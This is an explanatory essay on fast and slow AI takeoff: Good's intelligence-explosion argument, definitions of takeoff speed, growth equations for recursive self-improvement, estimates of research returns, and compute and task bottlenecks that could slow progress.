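# Fast and Slow AI Takeoff: Self-Improvement, General Capability and Tasks Without an End

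## What AI takeoff means and how its speed is defined

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Estimates of how long it would take range from minutes to decades. The speed matters for safety because developers today often find a fault in one version of a system and fix it in the next. A takeoff lasting days would leave no time for that, according to CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook.

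### Good's argument

The classic reason to expect a short takeoff comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
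3. So the machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first machine. A machine that designs better than people do can therefore produce one better than itself.
5. The new machine stands in the same position one rung higher, and it produces a better machine again.
6. Machine intelligence therefore climbs far above human intelligence, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

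Good left step 4 to the reader, and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). Good concluded that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was obedient enough to explain how people could keep it under control. Many retellings drop this proviso, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000. That forecast was wrong, but his argument is about what would follow if the machine were built, so it does not depend on the date.

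Steps 1 to 4 produce exactly one better machine. Any further improvement depends on step 5, which works only if each improvement is large enough, and comes soon enough, to sustain the next. Good did not state this premise. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likewise notes that Good only implied that the process can repeat.

Chalmers called the part about size the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, which allows only 2.5% in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% beyond the starting point. The thesis would also fail if intelligence had a ceiling, or if more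 intelligent systems were not reliably better designers.

Chalmers supported the thesis with the example of Turing, whose modest advantage in intelligence over an average person made an enormous difference to what he could design. Riley Harris's *Summary*, a short account of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports two objections. The first is that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design a computer. The second is that the example supports the thesis at only one point on the scale of intelligence, while the argument requires it to hold at every point. This objection is slightly too demanding, because Chalmers had already said the thesis need only hold for one class of systems, over enough steps to reach superintelligence (intelligence far above any human's). Still, the example of one person is weak evidence even for that narrower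 range.

Chalmers's derivation, taken strictly, shows only that superintelligence arrives at some point. To conclude that it arrives soon, he added the premise that later systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. He quotes a 1996 illustration by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known advocates of a fast takeoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems do that work on the machines they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Yudkowsky later abandoned both the estimate and the reliance on hardware trends. The example also assumes that every part of the work speeds up along with the processors. Ord calls the time for one pass round the loop the *generation time*. If some part of each pass, such as a long training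 run, takes three months however clever the researcher, the generation time cannot fall below three months.

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more, however much of the work people still do. The term includes loops that speed up progress only somewhat and loops that die out. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the loop is strong enough to make progress accelerate sharply. Evidence that AI writes code for its successors therefore supports recursive self-improvement, but doesn't show whether an explosion will follow.

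### Where takeoff starts and ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He started the clock at human-level machine intelligence and stopped it at superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he distinguished three durations:

- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries;
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
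- a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. Much of the later dispute is about takeoffs he would call moderate, so two categories are more useful here. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow takeoff lasts years or decades.

Bostrom placed a third mark, the "crossover", between the two end points. After it, a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. The reading group's summary uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary company is from this point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time. Its next improvement would arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. Google's product feeds back into Google's work, but the effect is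 tiny compared with that of other inputs.

Both ends of Bostrom's interval are hard to define. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra calls artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) and superintelligence "very slippery" terms. Some people apply "AGI" to fairly modest systems, so they date the start of takeoff earlier, which makes it look longer.

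Other researchers have tried end points that are easier to check. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training the first. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he forecast about three years between the two, and significantly superhuman AI within another year. People who agree on these dates can still disagree about whether takeoff is fast, because they may measure it from different starting points. By Davidson's measure, takeoff lasts about three years. Bostrom's definition starts only when AI matches people across the board,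 so the same forecast describes a takeoff of a year or less.

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in the physical world. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI automated all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI first improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, with little visible change outside the AI companies, and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the self-improvement loop becomes powerful only after machines have also automated the physical work that AI depends on, so the change takes years and people see signs of it earlier. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all and think automated science would add modestly to growth, or just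 keep it from falling.

### Christiano's economic test

Takeoff speed can also be defined by growth in world output. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

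Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. At 3% a year, a doubling takes more than 23 years. So even Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes four years of growth at several times that rate, followed by even faster growth. The test is whether the world passes through an intermediate stage in which AI has already transformed the economy. Even if it does, there would be very little time by political standards.

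History mostly fits the slow pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output, as far back as the records allowed, for doublings that were not preceded by one at least a quarter as fast, and found two. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, and had never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, most likely with no earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though records for that period are sparse. A takeoff that failed Christiano's test would therefore have no precedent in the past five thousand years, but would have one in the invention of farming.

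Christiano's test is an imperfect measure of AI capability because it uses world output, which also depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but accounts for little of the economy until it is almost transformative. Total output barely moves for years and then shoots up, so the takeoff counts as fast on the test even though the technology developed slowly.

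### Duration and discontinuity

A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above the earlier trend. Writers often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably, as CeSIA notes, but the two properties can come apart in both directions. Imagine a test of research skill on which the best human scores 100 and a score of 1,600 counts as far beyond human. AI could cross that gap in at least four ways:

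| Trend before AI scores 100 | Path from 100 to 1,600 | Duration | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score doubles every year | Score goes on doubling every year | Four years (slow) | None |
| Score doubles every year | A year to reach 200, one release that scores 800, a year to reach 1,600 | Two years (slow) | Two years' progress at once |
| Each doubling takes half as long as the last; the latest took four months | Doublings in two months, one month, two weeks and one week | Under four months (fast) | None |
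| Score doubles every year | One release scores 1,600 | A day (fast) | Four years' progress at once |

The third path causes most of the confusion. It has no jump, and someone who plotted the shrinking doubling times could have predicted it, yet the whole takeoff takes less than four months. The word "gradual" is therefore a poor guide to how much time people would have. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* makes the same point and leans towards the plainer labels "long duration" and "short duration".

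In a continuous takeoff, developers can learn about the next system by testing the present one, because the next will not be radically different. A long takeoff also gives them time to act on what they learn. On the third path, they can still learn from present systems but have almost no time to act.

### What improves when AI improves

A narrow system, such as a chess program, can do one kind of task and little else. General capability means ability across most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Today's language models acquire much of their breadth in *pretraining*, in which a model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. It is usually calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model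 gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. At a probability of one half the loss would be 0.69, and at certainty it would be zero.

Developers then train the model further. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes many recent gains in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model produces text that leads to an answer, and a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against a set of tests. When the answer passes, training makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Because grading is automatic, the method works best on problems whose answers a program can check. Salvaggio accepts that the gains are real but doubts that they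 bring the other abilities a system would need to drive its own improvement.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats progress in AI software as the product of cognitive labour, which designs new algorithms, and computing power for the experiments that test them. *Research compute* is the computing power used for experiments and training runs. If AI systems can do the research, a company could multiply the labour very quickly by copying the program, but it cannot copy chips.

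It matters for the same reason whether an improvement is in hardware or software. Factories have to produce more or faster chips before anyone can use them, but a company can immediately use better algorithms, data and code to get more out of the chips it already has. A *software intelligence explosion* would rely on software gains alone, with the stock of chips fixed. Cotra's fast and slow views differ over whether software gains are enough or the loop must also include factories. Ord adds that many models of such an explosion include gains in efficiency but not in intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, each no cleverer than before. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

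Good began with a machine that already surpassed people at everything, so he did not have to explain how it became so general. But Chalmers observes that the self-improvement loop could run on a single ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and that other abilities would grow with it only to the extent that they are linked to it. This leaves open what would carry a system from skill at one task to general capability. The likelihood of runaway growth may also depend on whether the task has an end. A program that must prove a particular theorem is finished once it has the proof, while one that must make as much money as possible never finishes.

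## The feedback loop of self-improvement and its equations

Whether each improvement can sustain the next, as Good assumed, depends on how the pace of improvement changes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed that pace as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, optimisation power hardly depends on how good the system is. Past the crossover, the system does most of the work on itself, so optimisation power rises as the system improves. Suppose optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and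 intelligence grows by a fixed amount every year. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

The ratio holds almost by definition. Forecasting with it requires specifying how quickly the difficulty rises, and most of the recent attempts use an equation from growth economics.

### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which research drives growth but ideas get harder to find. Economists call it *semi-endogenous*: growth comes from research inside the model, but it cannot last unless something outside the model keeps adding researchers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note that the model can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Ord writes its central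 equation as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much work AI can do on a given stock of chips.
- *dA/dt* is how fast A is rising at a particular moment.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- *λ* (lambda) allows for crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 1, a thousand times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 32 times as fast.
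- *β* (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find, since people find the easy ones first. The larger β is, the more each advance slows the next.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ ÷ A^β

This is Bostrom's ratio applied to percentage growth, with research effort divided by difficulty. If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows because difficulty keeps rising.

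Now suppose AI does all the research. Total AI labour is the computing power assigned to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

A gain in efficiency now makes the remaining ideas harder to find, but it also lets the same chips run more researchers. If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty, and the growth rate rises with every gain, even with no added chips. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

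Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the number of papers rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take eight months. Between these two cases, the number of papers doubles each time, as the number of researchers does, and every doubling takes two months.

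The substitution L = CA also assumes that labour rises in proportion to software quality. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers two cases. If software improvements make AI cheaper to run, labour does rise in proportion. If they make AI cheaper to train, a company can use the savings to train a more capable system, and labour rises in proportion only if the greater capability is worth a matching number of extra researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption of equal worth potentially questionable. It may understate the gain, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

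### How the doubling times change

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If λ−β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so the doublings take 6 months, then 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is about 46 months, so in the model efficiency becomes infinite before the end of the fourth year. If λ−β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, so the doublings take 6 months, then 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 and so on, and the total time grows without limit.

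| | λ−β = 0.2 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the first doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Length of the sixth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| Time for twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |

The point where a curve goes to infinity is a mathematical *singularity*. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects growth to actually reach one. People who use these models think the curve will fit for part of its length, much as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of room.

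Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down, because the switch from human to AI researchers would bring a one-off jump in L whatever the values of λ and β. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this jump from the roughly ten trillion tokens OpenAI can generate a day and the 500,000 or so that models use on a research task of up to eight hours. That is enough for about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies now employ.

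These numbers depend on the first expert-level systems needing no more compute to run than present ones. Forethought considers that such a system might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until efficiency improved. Still, it roughly guesses that the extra labour would cut the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month and each later one took 35% longer than the last, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, even though the feedback loop was weakening.

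### Two quantities called r

Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1+λ−β, while Forethought uses it for the *returns to research*, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When research effort grows at a steady rate, that number equals λ/β.

The ratio of λ to β and the exponent both equal 1 when λ and β are equal, and both are above 1 when λ is larger, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. But the ratio is 1.25 when λ is 1 and β is 0.8, and 2 when λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, while the exponent is 1.2 in both cases. The doublings get shorter at the same rate in both cases, because that rate depends on the difference between λ and β. An estimate of the ratio alone is therefore not enough to work out how quickly progress would accelerate.

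The ratio r is popular because it is easier to estimate than λ and β separately. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought makes this calculation for computer algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Research effort is harder to measure, but the numbers of American programming jobs and computer science degrees each grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson advise taking that number with "an especially large grain of salt".

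They put more weight on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For computer vision, Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and found a median r of 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle.

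Forethought's Eth and Davidson then make three adjustments. Epoch's computer vision estimate covers only the efficiency of training, so they raise r by up to a factor of two for improvements that developers make after or around training. They allow for perhaps another factor of two because software can also give AI new abilities. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. Finally, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from years when researchers had a growing number of chips for experiments, and a software intelligence explosion would happen with a fixed number. These adjustments are judgements, and they change r by more than its distance from 1.

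More recent estimates have the same difficulty. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Only the estimate for language models has a 90% interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data for those two fields are consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

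Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that does not rely on papers. After late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on their guess at how AI companies divide their research budgets. By this measure, research effort doubled about 1.7 times a year. The efficiency of training language models doubled about 1.6 times a year, which makes r just under 1.

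If compute has that much weight and the stock of chips is fixed, only the remaining third of research effort can keep growing as AI labour multiplies. In one standard model of how labour and compute combine, r then has to be divided by three, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. But researchers have not settled how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data from four AI companies and got divergent results.

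Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate if no other bottleneck appeared. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

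That calculation depends heavily on λ, and a λ of 1.40 is well above the limit of 1 in Ord's version of the equation. It means that twice as many researchers working at once make progress about 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher gets more done when others are added. If the ratio stays at about 1.39, lowering λ to 1 stretches the 17 months to about 23, and lowering it to 0.5 stretches them to about 44. So even if r were known exactly, the time to a tenfold speed-up could vary by a factor of more than two.

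The data have other weaknesses, which do not all point the same way:

- *Missing research effort.* Language models use ideas from other fields. The "residual connections" in today's models, for example, owe a great deal to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. Counting the work of one company leaves out academic research. If that research grew more slowly than the company's own, the true r is higher than the estimate.
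- *Credit that belongs to chips.* Some ideas pay off mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute and relatively small ones when they do not. If growth in compute made past ideas valuable, estimates of r are too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.
- *A mismatch in what A measures.* The estimates track how cheaply developers can train a system. The number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on how cheaply a system runs, and the returns there could be higher or lower.

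The equation itself may also fail. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while in an intelligence explosion research labour could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. As Ho and Whitfill point out, the equation has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. But experiments take time to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

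### Progress in steps

In the research equation, feedback is also instantaneous, so a better algorithm adds to the research workforce as soon as it is discovered. In practice, a company finds a better training method, trains a model with it, and only then has a better researcher. In August 2026, Ord showed that these steps change the conditions for a singularity.

He starts from the observation that each pass round the loop adds a finite amount. After any finite number of passes, capability is therefore still finite. It can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many passes finish before then, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. More exactly, a singularity requires two things, and together they guarantee one:

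- the generation times of all the passes add up to a finite total;
- the gains from all the passes add up to infinity.

Doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Suppose the passes take one year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. The generation time shrinks toward zero, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gain from each pass. If the nth pass instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the times shrink only slightly faster, but all the passes fit into about 101 years. Even a gain that dwindles as 1/n per pass then produces a singularity at the end of that period.

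Growth can still be extremely fast without a singularity. If the speed of improvement is the square of current capability, the continuous equation leads to a singularity. In the version with steps, each pass adds the square of the current value, so five three-month passes take capability from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in 15 months. This growth is much faster than exponential, yet capability is finite at every date. The standard continuous equation never produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Ord concludes that such growth is the usual result of a strong feedback loop.

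In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early model in which the generation time shrinks fast enough to produce a singularity in finite time. It uses the same numbers as Yudkowsky's later illustration: AI researchers speed up the computers they run on, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the series ends in a singularity at the end of year 4. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that this can happen without speed doubling every generation. The nth generation need only be n² times as fast as the first, though n times as fast is not enough.

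Now suppose no pass can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so by month 45 computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. The fifth doubling would have taken six weeks but now takes three months. At the end of year 4, when speed becomes infinite in Solomonoff's series, computers are only 32 times as fast. From then on they double four times a year, so they are 512 times as fast at the end of year 5 and about 8,000 times as fast at the end of year 6. Growth is now exponential because every pass takes the same time and brings the same proportional gain.

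Researchers disagree about how far generation times can fall. Chan and colleagues report that training runs at the leading companies can take three months or more. Forethought argues that runs could keep getting shorter. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut the run to a third of its length and still give the model ten times as much effective training. During an explosion, companies would have a strong reason to do this, since a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

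Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips. Finding a better way to pretrain takes months. An AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite its *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. A lower limit on generation times is a good reason to doubt a literal singularity but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress. If training runs shrank from three months to one week and no further, the loop would still run 13 times as fast. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up, even with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

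### Phases, ceilings and what measurements can show

Putting these limits together, Ord describes a plausible explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work. The generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Capability grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate.
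4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens out.

In the explosive phase, growth thus moves from one exponential to a steeper one. This depends on each pass bringing the same proportional gain, which Ord considers plausible but does not derive from anything more basic. If λ stays above β in the research equation, the proportional gain per pass keeps rising, so growth in the third phase would still be faster than exponential.

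The ceiling could be very high or fairly low. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. Progress might stall well before perfect reasoning, because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or available training data, or because of some weakness in the first system. Ord therefore objects to the common assumption that an explosion would end in near-omniscience. Forethought still gives reasons to expect a lot of room above human level. People differ widely in ability, and developers will probably train the first fully automated AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so large efficiency gains should remain.

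The equations are also hard to test in advance. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the returns at every level of capability, but researchers can measure returns only at the levels AI has already reached. Returns at higher levels could be strong enough to make up for weak ones now, or weak enough to cancel out strong ones. An r of 1.5 over the past decade would not prove that an explosion was coming, nor would an r of 0.8 rule one out. Ord treats such measurements as limited evidence. Close to the threshold, tiny differences in returns lead to completely different outcomes, and existing measures of AI capability are too rough to detect those differences.

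Accelerating growth would not show that capability will reach infinity either. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would rise roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord suggests also checking whether returns are rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink. He thinks it may be good to require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

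## What can slow the loop: compute, experiments, data and unautomated tasks

In the research equation, labour is the only input to progress, and once AI does the research, a company can multiply its labour by copying a program. But developers also need chips to run experiments, time to train each new model, data to train it on, and people to do whatever AI can't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) explains that whether a shortage of one of these holds back the rest depends on how *complementary* they are. Two inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can make up for the other. Drivers and cars, for example, are mostly complements. A taxi company that hires ten times as many drivers without buying any cars can gain some business by running its cars through the night, but it has no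 use for the remaining drivers.

### Computing power for experiments

Economists measure how well inputs replace each other with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). In the usual formula, with equal weight on research compute (K) and labour (L),

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, adding labour alone cannot raise output past a ceiling. When σ is exactly 1, output is √(KL). The table shows how output changes from a starting value of 1 when AI multiplies the labour and compute stays fixed.

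| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.714 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.833 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's version of the objection. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. Because ideas get harder to find, progress would slow again once it neared that limit. Estimates of σ from across the economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

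Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and they inferred σ from how much the companies increased compute per employee in response.

They fitted two versions of the model. One uses raw computing power as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. The other uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without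 extra experiments.

The two answers come from the same spending history. Chips got cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on them, which suggests that compute can replace researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. If compute is measured in these experiments, companies spent a growing share on it even as it became more expensive relative to researchers, which suggests that researchers can't easily replace it.

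Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In the first estimate, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would put a ceiling on progress.

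If σ is below 1 and the number of experiments is fixed, software growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances. In that case, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Forethought replies that the number of experiments need not be fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If experiments and labour double together, neither runs short, and acceleration again depends on whether λ is larger than β, whatever the value of σ. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether they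 have to.

According to Forethought, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Algorithmic progress did not slow as a result, which is some evidence that these experiments are not the bottleneck. Researchers may have learned to draw conclusions from smaller experiments instead. It is uncertain how far they can take this, since an intelligence explosion would require them to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a frontier run's compute.

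Forethought also doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. These figures usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. When eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every colleague were as good as the best one, their median guess was six times. Better researchers can design better experiments and stop failing ones early, which has no equivalent in most factories.

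From conversations like these, Forethought guesses that the ceiling is probably above 30 times today's pace, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. Limited compute then makes little difference at first. Ten times the labour raises output 2.8-fold if σ is 0.83 and 3.2-fold if it is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, output rises 20-fold at the lower value and 316-fold at the higher one. Forethought therefore expects a compute bottleneck to appear late, if at all. It estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone will bring a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year.

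### Tasks that only people can do

These calculations assume that AI can already do everything a researcher does. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* objects that when AI has automated 95% of a process, the remaining 5%, which might be taste, creativity or bureaucracy, can limit the overall speed. AI might find ways around this bottleneck, much as Indian drug makers in the 1990s avoided Western research costs by inventing cheaper manufacturing processes, though that took them years.

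Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds the problem into the research equation. The standard equation measures labour with a single number, so enough mediocre researchers can always match an excellent one. It implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same reasoning applies to millions of copies of a mediocre AI.

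His model divides research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much work a given amount of compute does on the tasks AI can perform. *Capability* is the share of tasks AI can perform. The tasks are complements, with a baseline σ of 0.61.

Suppose efficiency improves without limit while AI remains able to do only 95% of the tasks. People move to the remaining 5%, where each task gets 20 times as much human effort as before. If no task could make up for another, total research effort would level off at 20 times what people could manage alone. At Tadepalli's baseline the limit is about 2,200 times, much higher than the remark about the last 5% suggests, but it rises only when AI learns to do more of the tasks.

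Suppose AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient. It can do more kinds of work, but the same chips supply the same amount of AI labour, which has to cover more tasks. Total research effort can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

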